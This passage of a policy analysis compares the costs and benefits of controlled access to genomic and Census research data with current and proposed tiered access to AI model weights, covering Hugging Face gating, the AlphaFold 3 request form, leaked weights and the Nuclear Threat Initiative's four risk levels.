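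On 21 October 2025, almost nine months after the rule took effect, one American medical school told its researchers that it had paused access to dbGaP and NIH's other controlled repositories (Wake Forest CTSI, *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance*, 2025). More than 25 internal teams, helped by outside contractors, were working through 110 "complex controls" and aimed to finish by January 2026, or by the end of March at the latest. For a scientist there, a pause of two to five months would be as long as the original wait for the data, although no committee had found anything wrong with the research.

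NIH's estimate of 9,784 hours does not include the work of making computers comply. NIH told the government's budget office that the forms impose no cost on respondents beyond their time and do not affect small businesses differently. Both statements are reasonable if they refer only to ticking a box that says the computers comply. Actually complying is expensive, and much of the expense is fixed. A university with two dbGaP users has to meet the same 110 controls as one with 200, unless it rents space on a system that already complies. At a hypothetical $200,000 a year, compliance would cost $1,000 per user at the university with 200 users and $100,000 per user at the one with two.

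The money does buy some protection. Login controls and monitoring should make breaches such as the compromised servers on GAO's list rarer, though they would have done little about users whose research went beyond their requests. The standard also relies on attestation by an investigator, usually a scientist who doesn't run the computers, and when GAO reported, NIH did not routinely check whether such attestations were true. It is sensible to let a university carry on if it has a plan to fix its gaps, but without checks NIH can't tell whether the university is following the plan.

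### The draft policy of December 2025

In December 2025, NIH proposed extending controlled access beyond genomes. The draft covers 11 types of human data, including measurements of proteins and gene activity, personal health and financial records, precise locations, and scans of the face or head. NIH-supported researchers could share these data openly only if participants had explicitly consented to open sharing and the institution judged the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement called for open release. Institutions would have to protect the data even if they never shared them through a repository, so the rules would burden scientists who generate data as well as those who request them.

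The Treehouse group spent months applying for the data in its collection, then put the resulting gene-activity profiles on a public website, where others can use them without applying. The draft NIH policy lists gene-activity data among the types that would need access controls. NIH would not require controls on data shared before the policy took effect, but a similar collection built later with NIH support would probably need either participants' explicit consent to open sharing or a committee to review access requests.

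Some of the proposals would reduce work, mostly for people who submit data. NIH would stop applying its genomic policy to non-human data, set a single threshold of 100 participants for large genomic studies, and stop individual institutes from expanding the policy's scope. Universities could let offices other than an ethics board review the certificates that accompany submitted data. Requesters would benefit from a proposed rule that data go to a repository within six months of generation and that the repository release them immediately, subject to its own operations.

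NIH wrote that it was responding in part to GAO's recommendation to monitor users proactively. For repositories outside NIH's own system, the draft's minimum conditions are advance review of requests, proof of the requester's identity, restrictions on countries of concern, and a security standard such as NIST SP 800-171. None of these requires a repository to check what users do after approval.

NIH took comments until 18 March 2026. It asked in particular whether existing repositories could absorb the extra demand, whether it had chosen the right types of data, and whether small amounts of some types should be exempt. If more data require approval from committees whose members review requests in their spare time, applicants will wait longer unless somebody pays for more reviewers or reduces the number of reviews per project.

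### Which costs buy protection

Checking who an applicant is takes little time and could have exposed the fake American affiliation in the ABCD case. EGA's *Best Practices* recommends that committees using the European Genome-phenome Archive look for an institutional email address, search for the applicant's publications, and confirm that the employer exists and still employs the person. Repeating the check for every request adds nothing. Under the registered-access model described in GA4GH's *A new access tier for genomic and health related data*, an organisation verifies a researcher once, and the researcher can then get data in that tier without waiting.

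Reading participants' original consent forms is slow but useful. NIH's records include cases of datasets labeled with the wrong restrictions, an error that a committee could not have noticed from the label alone. In Lawson and colleagues' survey, 20 of the 32 committee members who answered a question about this practice said their committees always or often read the forms.

The institution's signature matters because the institution can punish its own staff, as Cleveland State University did when it dismissed Bryan Pesta. It is less clear why NIH needs a new signature for every request and renewal. The university endorsed each of Pesta's requests, apparently without noticing a problem. One signed agreement a year covering all of an investigator's projects would bind the university just as firmly, and might give the signing official time to review it.

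Renewals justify some of the work they require, since NIH found some of its known violations by reviewing the reports that come with them. That is a reason to read each report carefully once, but not to send the same project to every committee whose data it uses. Heping Zhang of Yale suggested in 2017 that a single committee should handle such renewals.

The requirement for an ethics waiver is harder to defend, because a board can spend months deciding that research on de-identified data doesn't need its review, and nobody has examined the research any more closely as a result. The requirement is worth keeping where participants were promised that a board would review later uses. Silverman proposed that studies that require a waiver ask their own boards whether they still need it, and why.

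A request that sits unread for two months is no safer than one that sits unread for three days, and the National Cancer Institute's committee applied the same NIH policy as the committees that answered within a week. Slow committees may read more carefully once they start, but nobody has compared violations among the users that fast and slow committees approved. NIH could make that comparison because it has the dates of every request and a record of every violation.

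## Which researchers avoid controlled data, and what is lost

A researcher who expects to wait months for access can use other data or study another question instead of applying. Repositories have no record of this avoidance, so the evidence has to come from asking researchers or observing what they do when access becomes easier.

### How geneticists choose a database

Spector-Bagdady, Ryan and colleagues interviewed 23 academic geneticists in the United States between March and July 2020 for *A Double-Edged Sword* (2024). *The Genetic Data Market* (Spector-Bagdady, 2025), which draws on those interviews and a later survey, concludes that researchers mostly use whatever data are readily available. They need large samples and want to avoid collecting data themselves, which is slow and expensive. Knowing someone at the database also helps, and researchers often keep these contacts when they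 change universities and pass them on to their students.

The interviewees associated easy access most closely with company-owned databases, such as that of the consumer genetic-testing firm 23andMe, but these caused problems at publication. One company limits outside researchers to publishing results for 10,000 genetic variants per paper. A journal rejected one interviewee's paper because the company would not allow its data to be deposited in a repository such as dbGaP. Survey respondents also gave more weight to easy access and a good database than to later limits on publication. This suggests that an obstacle at the start, such as a committee's review, deters researchers more than an equally serious one at the end.

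Interviews like these can show that a motive exists, but not how common it is. The team recruited people who had published a paper using a genomic database, which excluded anyone who abandoned an application and published nothing. It deliberately drew half the sample from users of company databases, and 46 per cent of the authors it contacted responded. The team judged that 23 interviews were enough to identify the main themes, which is reasonable for compiling a list of reasons.

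The later survey, of 294 US researchers, is less discouraging for controlled data. *Differences Between Government, Consortium, and Private Database Stewards Impacting the Genomic Data* (2026) reports that respondents generally had a choice of databases and put data quality first. They had recently shifted towards government and consortium databases and away from company ones, which imposed the most restrictions. Spector-Bagdady's examples of government databases (dbGaP, UK Biobank and All of Us) all control access, so at least some of these researchers were moving towards data with access committees. Her consortium examples include the 1000 Genomes Project, whose data anyone can download, so others may have been moving towards open data. Respondents named incomplete data as the biggest challenge in using government databases, which is evidence against the idea that the application process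 is the main thing keeping geneticists away.

The survey probably also missed people who had given up on databases. In *Genetic Researchers’ Use of and Interest in Research With Diverse Ancestral Groups*, which uses the same survey, the researchers warn that people with strong opinions about databases may have been more likely to respond. They also discarded incomplete responses because several people had stopped when the three database categories confused them.

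Some datasets go unused because of consent terms rather than paperwork. One interviewee called consent a big barrier because participants in many datasets had agreed to narrower uses than the researcher had in mind. Leaving those data unused respects the participants' wishes, so it shouldn't count as a loss caused by controlled access. The same person suspected that some scientists deliberately write narrow consent forms so they can publish their findings without sharing the data.

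### A consortium that persisted

PRIMED, an NIH-funded consortium, aims to improve polygenic scores for populations in which existing scores work badly. Its members began by identifying about 130 data sources. *Data Sharing in the PRIMED Consortium* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes how they got access to the ones in dbGaP. Each investigator files a separate application with the same title, research statement and list of collaborators, and requests the same datasets, in some cases more than a hundred. Investigators can share a dataset, or results derived from it, only with colleagues a committee has also approved for it.

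Keeping everyone's access valid has proved difficult. Each application has its own renewal date and sometimes its own ethics approval to renew, and some committees reject a whole project because of a problem with one request. Fixing a request can take weeks or months. If ten members each had a 95 per cent chance of valid access on a given day, all ten would have it 60 per cent of the time. The consortium's coordinating centre wrote its own software to track who may see which data, which few laboratories could afford to do.

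PRIMED's members could not pool some data at all, because All of Us, UK Biobank and several other collections require individual records to stay on their own platforms. For some biobanks with such limits, PRIMED has local analysts run the same analysis at each site and then combines the results. Closed platforms make misuse easiest to detect, but Smith and colleagues call their spread an ongoing barrier to pooled analysis.

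People whose ancestry is rare in existing collections may lose the most. Spector-Bagdady notes that in a leading catalogue of genome-wide studies, 78 per cent of participants are of European ancestry and 2.4 per cent are of African ancestry. The All of Us dataset is far more diverse, but it is separate from the larger databases and harder to combine with them because its consent is more comprehensive. Access rules can explain only part of the imbalance, since much of it arises when scientists recruit participants.

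Smith and colleagues propose that a consortium file one application for all its institutions. NIH's new application system goes some way towards that.

### Easier access or better data

A fair test of whether control reduces reuse would match open and controlled datasets of similar size, age and quality, then count the studies that came from each. The earlier comparisons of website visitors with approved projects neither matched datasets nor counted studies. Even a careful count could mislead, since an open dataset may attract more users because it is larger or better documented, and a controlled one may be used often because no other dataset contains the same records.

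Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026), in *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*, found 589 papers by US-based economists that used confidential US Census Bureau records between 1991 and 2019, out of 91,570 papers in all. Of the papers using Census data, 14.6 per cent appeared in one of the five most prestigious economics journals, compared with 7.7 per cent of the rest.

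Part of that gap reflects who gets to use the data. Fifty-nine per cent of the Census papers had an author who had already published in one of those five journals, compared with 38 per cent of the other papers. Among papers by the same author, the Census papers are still 50 per cent more likely to appear in those journals.

Comparing papers by the same author controls for talent, but it doesn't isolate the value of the data. An economist who must write a proposal, pass a background check and travel to a secure room will probably save that effort for a good idea, so the obstacles could raise the average quality of the papers while reducing their number.

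### When a data centre opens nearby

*How Does Data Access Shape Science* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) comes closest to measuring what is lost when data are hard to access. Economists who wanted to use Census records originally had to work at the bureau's headquarters near Washington. Between 1994 and 2019, 31 secure research data centres opened around the country, and their timing depended largely on chance. An opening could depend on a change in a university's leadership, and the National Science Foundation, which helped pay for the centres, wanted to spread them across regions. Stanford did not get one until 2010 because nearby Berkeley already had one.

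The study follows 10,060 economists who work mainly with data. It compares changes in output between those with a centre at their own university and those without one, adjusting for each person's usual productivity and for trends at universities of similar research standing.

| Outcome, per economist per year | Sample average | Increase with a local centre | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers using the confidential data | 0.005 | About 0.006 | 116% to 118% |
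| Papers in top journals | 0.126 | About 0.023 | About 18% |
| Publications weighted by citations | 4.9 | 1.24 to 1.71 | 25% to 35% |

Use of the data more than doubled, but from a very low level. A department with 50 such economists would produce about one more paper with Census data every three years and roughly one more top-journal paper every year, so at most about a quarter of those extra top-journal papers can have used the data. When Nagaraj and Tranchero exclude everyone who used the data directly, their estimates fall by a similar share, only 21 to 25 per cent.

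They attribute most of the gain to economists who learn from colleagues' work with the records and then take up similar topics and methods. The gains appear only among people who cite research based on the data or have colleagues who use the data. Some economists seem to have turned to other administrative records, and interviewees said foreign ones were often easier to get. This is also a form of avoidance, because a researcher may end up studying another country's firms or workers instead of American ones.

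Most of the effect was on economists who never used the data, so universities that opened a centre may also have been helping their economists in other ways. Nagaraj and Tranchero tested this. Theorists gained nothing, while economists at other universities in the same city as a centre did gain. Host universities did not hire more star researchers, and their economists were no more likely to mention grants. These checks make it fairly convincing that the centres themselves caused the gains, although Nagaraj and Tranchero accept that they could not track changes in people's connections to journal editors. Top journals also have limited space, so some of the extra papers may have displaced work by economists elsewhere.

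The new centres mainly removed travel and made people more aware of the data. They kept the bureau's usual checks on proposals, people and results, so the doubling is evidence only about travel and awareness, not about the effect of removing review. Nagaraj and Tranchero add that their results may not apply where researchers face smaller barriers.

Researchers 50 miles from a centre use the data less than half as much, and beyond about five miles the users are mainly economists with outside funding, who can pay an assistant to obtain clearance and go in their place. One administrator told Nagaraj and colleagues that an hour's commute is enough to discourage a researcher from ever applying. Researchers whose universities don't belong to the group running a centre usually also pay $15,000 to $20,000 a year.

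Some researchers who don't use controlled data have never considered them, and a shorter application form wouldn't help with that. After a centre opened, economists there cited earlier Census-based papers 26 to 42 per cent more often, although they could have read those papers before. Similarly, most of the geneticists interviewed for *The need to redefine genomic data sharing* thought that more data, possibly from repositories they had never heard of, would stimulate their research.

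### Burdens as a way of sorting people

Economists have argued that burdens that look wasteful can help direct benefits to the people who gain most from them. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, use the word "ordeal" for a burden that people must bear to qualify for a benefit, although the burden itself helps nobody. Suppose a welfare payment would give one person 100 units of well-being and another 10, and the welfare office can't tell them apart. If the trouble of claiming it reduces each person's well-being by 11 units, the second person won't apply. The first still gains 89, and the office has saved a payment that would have done little good. Eyal and Herlitz give long waits, travel and form-filling as examples from health care, and applicants for controlled data face all three.

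Nichols and Zeckhauser say the argument holds only if the restrictions burden impostors substantially more than they burden the intended recipients. In their simplest example, however, the burden is the same for both, and the sorting works because the person who should be excluded values the payment less. For controlled data, the people to exclude are those who would misuse the data, so paperwork sorts applicants well only if misusers find it more burdensome than honest researchers do, or want the data less.

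A person who weighs costs and benefits will apply when

*pV* > *C* + *qL*

Here *p* is the chance of approval, *V* is the data's value to the applicant, and *C* is the burden of paperwork, waiting and secure computers. For an applicant who has to lie on the form, *q* is the chance of exposure and *L* is the loss that exposure would bring. An honest applicant can ignore the last term.

The numbers below are invented, but the order of the rows is plausible.

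| Applicant | Expected value (*pV*) | Burden (*C*) | Expected penalty (*qL*) | Applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor at a large university | 100 | 20 | 0 | Yes |
| Graduate student | 20 | 25 | 0 | No |
| Small foreign laboratory | 60 | 80 | 0 | No |
| Dishonest academic with a mild interest | 30 | 20 | 40 | No |
| Well-resourced bad actor | 500 | 30 | 50 | Yes |

A graduate student must first persuade a supervisor to apply. The wait for access, which averaged five to six months for the Treehouse group, then takes up more than a tenth of a four-year doctorate. The student may want the data for only one chapter and could use another dataset instead. Because the burden is large and the value is modest, the student doesn't apply, although nobody had a reason to exclude them.

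A small foreign laboratory may value the data highly, for instance because dbGaP has the only large collection on a rare disease. Getting access is also unusually hard and expensive for it, since it may have no office that deals with NIH and few users to share the cost of secure computers. These burdens exclude it for being small and far away, neither of which indicates whether it would misuse the data.

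A well-resourced bad actor, such as an intelligence service or a data broker, can pay people to fill in forms, wait without missing a deadline and buy secure computers. It may also want the data more than any honest applicant does. In the table, if the burden on everyone were six times as heavy, the professor would give up and the bad actor would still apply. The condition fails on both counts for this applicant, because the burden is relatively light for it and it values the data more.

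That last case has limits. Mark Daly argues that re-identifying strangers offers little reward. If that holds for most genomic data, and not only for summary statistics, few organisations would value the data at anything like 500. An ordeal can also stop people who misuse data casually, such as someone curious about a neighbour, because they won't spend weeks on it.

The expected penalty separates honest from dishonest applicants better than the paperwork does, because it falls mainly on those who lie. If the burden were halved for everyone in the table, the student and the small laboratory would apply, and the mildly interested dishonest academic would still stay away. But the penalty deters people only if it is credible. Bryan Pesta had a tenured job to lose and was not deterred, although he denies misleading NIH. The researcher who obtained the ABCD data with a fake American affiliation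 had no job at that university to lose.

### Whether the deterred had good reasons to apply

Defenders of ordeals can reply that many people who give up had weak reasons to ask. Zeckhauser writes in *Strategic Sorting* that ordeals aim to direct scarce resources to people who get more value from them, on the presumption that these people are more willing to bear the burden. Access offices do receive poor requests, and trial-data platforms refuse some because the data cannot answer the question. If applying were effortless, committees would receive more poor requests, and serious applicants would wait longer.

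Weakly motivated users can also do harm by accident. If as many as 2.5 per cent of users leak data unintentionally, as medConfidential's count for UK Biobank could imply, 1,000 more users would mean about 25 more leaks, even if all of them were honest. This is the best argument for placing some burden on applicants, because it holds even if the burden deters honest and dishonest people equally.

The reply is weaker for data than for welfare payments, for which the theory was developed. Money paid to someone who hardly needs it is no longer available to others, but many researchers can use the same dataset. The only benefits of turning away a mildly interested researcher are some saved review time and a lower risk of a leak.

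The case for ordeals also depends on people knowing what the benefit is worth to them. Applicants for controlled data often don't know this until they see the files, as the Treehouse group found after waiting months for the wrong dataset. Someone with a speculative idea has to go through the whole application and wait before learning whether the idea can work.

Even researchers who correctly judge what controlled data would be worth to them have little reason to consider what colleagues might learn from the results. At the Census centres, most of the measured gain went to economists who never used the records themselves. Some researchers will therefore stay away from projects that would have been worth the effort once the benefits to others were counted.

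The extra work that followed the opening of a Census centre was not obviously weak. Citation-weighted output rose by 25 to 35 per cent, more than the 18 per cent rise in top-journal papers, whereas we would expect mostly minor papers if distance had mainly kept out economists with poor ideas. These figures cover everything the economists published, so we can't tell from them how good the additional Census papers were on their own.

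Preventing leaks is a better reason to keep some burden, but a repository can reduce leaks without making researchers wait or travel. The new Census centres kept the records on the bureau's servers and checked results before release, and use of the data still more than doubled.

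## How model weights are restricted now, and the tiers proposed

A developer that wants some control over who uses an AI model can keep the weights on its own servers and let users query the model there, much as the Census centres hold on to their records. It can also send copies of the weights to people who apply, as NIH's dbGaP does with genomes. Both arrangements existed by late 2026, but applicants for weights have to provide much less on their forms than NIH applicants do.

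### Gated models on Hugging Face

Developers who share weights mostly do so through Hugging Face, a website with more than two million models. Anyone can download most of them, but a model's owner can restrict access. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, users must then log in and agree to share their username and email address with the owner. The owner can also ask for details such as the user's employer, country or intended use, or require the user to tick a box accepting a non-commercial licence. Access is granted to individuals, not organisations, so employers do not sign on users' behalf. Hugging Face describes no check on whether the answers are true.

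Under automatic approval, the default, users get the files as soon as they agree to share their details. Under manual approval, the request waits until the owner accepts or rejects it, and a rejected user cannot ask again. Owners can also write software that accepts requests meeting their conditions. Meta, for instance, took requests on its own website when it first released its language model Llama 2. Owners whose licence forbids distribution in the European Union can block users there, whom Hugging Face locates by IP address.

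The owner can see each applicant's name, username, email address, request status and time of application. A newer version of the instructions, current in October 2026, also lists the time of the decision and an option to "reset" a request, which ends the user's access and makes them apply again. Owners can withdraw access at any time without notice. This stops further downloads, but owners, like NIH, cannot delete copies that users have already saved.

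Some owners use the gate only to get users to accept terms. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a family of open models from Switzerland whose gate records that each user has accepted an acceptable-use policy. The weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets users pass them on, so the developers' records cover only the people who downloaded the weights directly from them.

### How many people get through

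Nobody appears to have published approval rates, refusals or waiting times for gated models. Owners who review requests manually could now calculate all three from the report Hugging Face gives them. The closest thing to a published waiting time is a sample message in Hugging Face's instructions for owners, saying that review may take two to three days.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined the 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in any week between June 2020 and August 2025. Gated models made up about 3.6 per cent of downloads in 2025, compared with none up to 2022. Models that only required users to accept conditions accounted for 2.4 per cent, and models that also required users to share information accounted for 1.2 per cent.

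The figures from Longpre and colleagues do not clearly support their conclusion that gating is increasing. The share of downloads going to models that only required users to accept conditions fell from 3.3 per cent in 2024 to 2.4 per cent in 2025. Longpre and colleagues count this as a rise because they compare 2025 with all earlier years combined. The figures also leave out everyone the owner refused and everyone who gave up, because they cover only downloads.

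Complaints are easier to find. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classified 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on Hugging Face. Access and licensing accounted for 113 of the 399 topics in threads about text models (28 per cent), but only 24 of 382 (6 per cent) for models that also handle images or sound. The paper found that access problems centred on Meta's Llama models, which probably explains much of the difference, since Llama made up seven of the 21 text models and two of the 17 others. People who got access without trouble had no reason to start a thread about it, so these figures can't be turned into a refusal rate.

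Individual posts describe problems with Meta's access process. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user reports that Meta approved a request on its own website but rejected one for the same model on Hugging Face. An independent researcher whom Meta had refused access to the image model SAM 3.1 asked the company to reset the request so that they could correct any errors (landrock0720, in *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*). At NIH, the researcher could have revised and resubmitted the application.

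In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, one user tells another, who is waiting for access to Llama models, that other organisations have already published ungated versions. A gate covers only one copy of a model, and Hugging Face hosts many adapted copies. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mostly convert models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22 per cent of recent downloads. An applicant Meta refuses may therefore be able to get nearly the same model elsewhere on the site, so for popular models the gate is more useful for recording who the users are than for keeping people out.

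### Weights on application

AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, is the best-documented case of a biological model with its own application form. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs first offered it only through a web server. Scientists objected that they could not reproduce the results without the code and weights, according to a report in *Nature* quoted by Human Progress. Google DeepMind then released the code to anyone for non-commercial use and the weights to academics on request.

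The request form for Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 weights asks for an organisational email address, the applicant's name and country, and the name, country and website of a non-commercial organisation. Universities, non-profit institutes, government bodies, and educational and journalistic organisations qualify. Google has sole discretion over approval and aims to reply within two to three business days. Boston University tells its researchers to expect an answer within a few hours to a few days.

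After the personal details, the form asks only whether the applicant will share the weights with colleagues, for example on a university's computing cluster. It doesn't ask what the applicant wants to study, and nobody at the institution countersigns. The main conditions are that users must not do commercial work with the model, train a competing model on its output or pass the weights outside their organisation. These terms mostly protect a business, which is reasonable for a company that uses the model to develop drugs. However, a person planning harm could truthfully meet every stated criterion by working at a university.

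The form binds users more tightly than most Hugging Face gates do. Every copy of the weights contains an identifier linked to the request, and Google records each download so that it can investigate violations. If a copy became public with its identifier intact, Google could trace it to the person who requested it. Sharing copies within an institution would make this tracing less reliable, and the University of Hong Kong tells each user to request and keep a personal copy.

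Other developers in biology have released part of their work or reviewed requests one at a time. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports tests of whether language models will help to design toxins. Its authors published their evaluation and training code but reserved the prompts and the weights of BioSafe-Guard, a model they fine-tuned for the project, for verified researchers, and they review each request individually. The protein-model company Evolutionary Scale offers ESM3 through a hosted service and makes a smaller version openly available for academic research.

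Some developers restrict what the model can do instead of who can have it. *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper on a model of viral proteins, notes that the developers of the smaller ESM3 removed viral sequences from its training data. Evo's developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data for their genome model. Excluding data requires no applications and still works after a copy leaves the developer's hands, unless someone retrains the model on the missing data. However, virologists lose the capability along with everyone else.

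### Gated weights that leaked

In February 2023, Meta announced its language model LLaMA and offered the weights to academics and other researchers who applied. About a week later, a copy was circulating publicly. Meta continued to send the model to approved researchers, but it could not recall the public copy. That July, it released Llama 2 on much looser terms.

The weights of Stable Diffusion, an image model from the British company Stability AI, also leaked online in August 2022, after the company gave them to researchers ahead of a planned public release. The leak mattered less because the company was about to publish the weights anyway. In January 2024, a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

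The customer in the Mistral case was genuine. Meta never publicly identified who leaked LLaMA, so we can't say whether a stricter review would have caught that person. We also can't calculate a leak rate from three cases, because nobody has counted the gated releases that stayed private, and some leaks may never have become public.

### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's four levels

The most detailed proposal for weight tiers comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts models into four levels by how much they could help someone misuse biology, for example by making a virus more harmful. The conditions for receiving the full model are stricter than those for using a hosted version, where the developer can monitor use.

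| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Trained on proteins or genomes from across life, not validated by experiment | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that escape existing immunity | The same, with a reason for access | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
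| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | The same, with a specific project that needs the model | The same as level 2's full model, with a reason for access |

For a level 2 model, the reviewer would check the applicant's email address or telephone number and look for a link to a relevant institution or group. At level 3, the reviewer would also confirm the applicant's identity, for example by video call or government identification, and look for publications, conference appearances or an employer with a relevant mission. At level 4, the reviewer would also check the project, for example by reading its grant documents, confirming its institution's support or talking to a colleague who knows the plans. Carter and Butchello present these as options and accept that decisions will depend on reviewers' good-faith judgement.

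The level 3 and 4 checks are much stronger than the AlphaFold 3 form, and they include a call to a colleague, which NIH's published procedure does not. But the framework requires less than DNA synthesis companies do. When a customer orders a sequence that resembles part of a pathogen, those companies often ask for proof that the customer's institution is legitimate and a signed approval from its biosafety officer. This is odd, because a DNA order is a single shipment, while someone who holds a model's weights can copy and use them indefinitely.

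Developers could send out the weights of models at every level. Even a level 4 model, trained on dangerous pathogens and confirmed in the laboratory, could go to an applicant with a suitable project. Carter and Butchello say the licence for models at levels 3 and 4 should forbid further sharing. They leave developers to choose whether to ask for a signature or let people work with the weights inside a protected system that blocks downloads.

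The developer would normally assign the level too. Carter and Butchello list features that should raise it, such as training on newly generated experimental data, an ability to produce working designs unlike anything in nature, and usefulness across many organisms. They also point to a scoring guide by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe. They concede that no accepted method exists, and that organisations they interviewed often decided case by case with little guidance. A laboratory that wants its model widely used and cited has an incentive to call it level 2, and the framework has no outside body to challenge that choice.

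Either the developer or a platform hosting several models would verify users. Small academic groups often lack the staff to keep verifying users, so Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms. A platform built around one funder or collaboration could use membership as evidence that someone is a real researcher. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, is planning similar managed access to its own data and models, with tiers based on the potential for misuse.

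The framework draws on six case studies, interviews with 15 experts and a workshop in September 2025. The case studies include a small foundation that restricts data mainly so that contributing scientists can publish first, and a US national laboratory that never releases its model of how epidemics would spread in the United States. Government agencies send questions to the laboratory, whose staff run the model and brief them on the answers. These cases are evidence that restricted access can operate, but none tested whether reviewers can recognise a bad applicant. NTI says its next steps are to define the risk tiers more clearly and work with partners on a demonstration platform.

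### Other proposals for verified researchers

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) extends the idea to general-purpose models. Most models could stay open, but only credentialed researchers could download a frontier model that crosses a defined safety threshold and still offers a clear scientific benefit. The paper leaves open whether some models will eventually become too capable for any such tier.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) also has three tiers, but these are layers of protection for the same model, not levels of danger. The first establishes who the researcher is and makes an institution accountable for them. The second screens the sequences that the model generates, and the third looks for behaviour that doesn't fit the researcher's declared purpose. The paper borrows this structure from banking, where staff verify a customer once and then monitor the account for signs of money laundering. It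 argues that identity checks alone miss gradual misuse, while monitoring without verified identities can't show who is responsible. The last two layers only work if someone can see what the user is doing, so they offer little protection when the weights run on the user's own computer.

Two papers that test models' biological abilities would divide access by task. *ABC-Bench* (2026) measured how well AI agents perform laboratory-related work. It suggests that models refuse to help anyone evade the checks on DNA orders, but that users get tiered access to help with designing DNA fragments and operating laboratory robots. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of which biological questions models should refuse, would withhold one class of content from almost everyone and open another to verified scientists whose institutions oversee them. This works for a hosted model that can give different users different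 answers, but a developer who distributes weights would need to make separate versions with and without the ability.

These plans all lack a deployed system for verifying users. *BioTIER* notes that systems for verifying users by institution exist in neighbouring fields, but that nobody has systematically deployed them for AI and biosecurity. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes software built around NTI's earlier recommendations. The software screens each design, decides what to release based on the risk and the user's verified status, and never releases a design it has classed as one to refuse. It has an interface for a user-verification service but does not include one.

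### Vetted access to hosted models

The largest vetting programmes cover models whose weights never leave the developer. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxes some restrictions on computer-security work for people who verify their identity. An automated system verifies individuals. In April, OpenAI added further tiers for users who authenticate themselves as defenders of computer systems, and gave users in the highest tiers access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more capable and permissive in security work.

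Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to expand its cyber defence programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It describes this as a shift from limiting what models can do to verifying who uses them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI wants objective criteria for granting access, so that legitimate users of all sizes can qualify. Anthropic was more selective that month and offered its Claude Mythos Preview model only to organisations it had chosen.

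OpenAI's current form for businesses, *Request Daybreak Access*, requires additional identification and information about professional use. The company says it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse, and that they work alongside its other safeguards. Approved users must still follow the usual rules, which, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, are meant to prevent data theft, malware creation, and destructive or unauthorised testing.

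The identity checks in these programmes resemble those that NTI proposes for weights, but the consequences of a false approval are very different. If OpenAI approves the wrong person, it can see their requests, block some of them and close the account. A developer that sends weights to the wrong person cannot take the model back by closing the account. Moderately good identity checks may be enough for OpenAI because other safeguards can catch what they miss, but that does not show that the same checks would be enough for weights.

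### The arguments for and against gating

Supporters of gating biological models argue that the main protection must come from outside the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that many of these models, unlike a chatbot, have no representation of the user's intent and can't refuse a request. Carter and Butchello add that gating makes other safeguards possible, because anyone who holds a fully open model can remove its built-in protections and use it without oversight.

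*Beyond the Binary* argues that legal terms offer little practical security once weights are public, citing the alleged military use of Meta's open models, which their licence prohibited. This supports some control over who gets the weights, but it also counts against tiers that depend on a signed promise not to share them.

Critics say that access controls exclude people for reasons unrelated to risk. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), based on interviews with developers of open language models, argues that approval-based licensing discriminates against some regions and organisations. A developer at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, could not apply for Llama because their identity showed they were in mainland China. Carter and Butchello accept a version of this criticism, warning that measures of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions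 over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One of their interviewees wanted a person rather than software to weigh unusual cases.

Registration itself can deter researchers. One interviewee told Carter and Butchello that some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. International users might also distrust a platform run by the US government. Because many journals and funders require open data and tools, a scientist who restricts access to a model may find it harder to publish the work.

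Supporters answer that a hosted model can reach more people than open weights do, because the service can supply the expensive computers and technical skill needed to run a large model. Some services let users adapt the model with their own data without seeing the weights. Hosting suits a biologist who only wants predictions, but is less useful to a scientist who wants to check how the model works or rebuild it, as those who complained about AlphaFold 3 did. Carter and Butchello count reproducibility and peer review among the legitimate reasons for giving people the full model.

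## What the data record predicts for weight tiers

Nobody has published approval rates, waiting times or leak counts for a weight tier, so any forecast has to rely on the records of repositories that have reviewed data requests since 2007. The comparison is valid only where the two access systems are similar. The two systems differ most in what reviewers have to judge and in the consequences of a mistake.

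### A rule that reviewers can check

NIH's committees can check a proposal against a written consent restriction, and two careful readers will usually agree on whether it complies. Reviewers for a dangerous model would have no such restriction to check against and would have to judge whether the applicant intends harm and whether the applicant's computers are secure against theft.

The data record offers little evidence that reviewers can judge whether applicants will misuse data or keep it secure. NIH approved Bryan Pesta's request for the ABCD data while it was investigating his use of another dataset. When a few foreign requests looked doubtful, NIH excluded whole countries because it couldn't examine every request from them closely. It relies on signed statements about security, and GAO found that it does not proactively check them.

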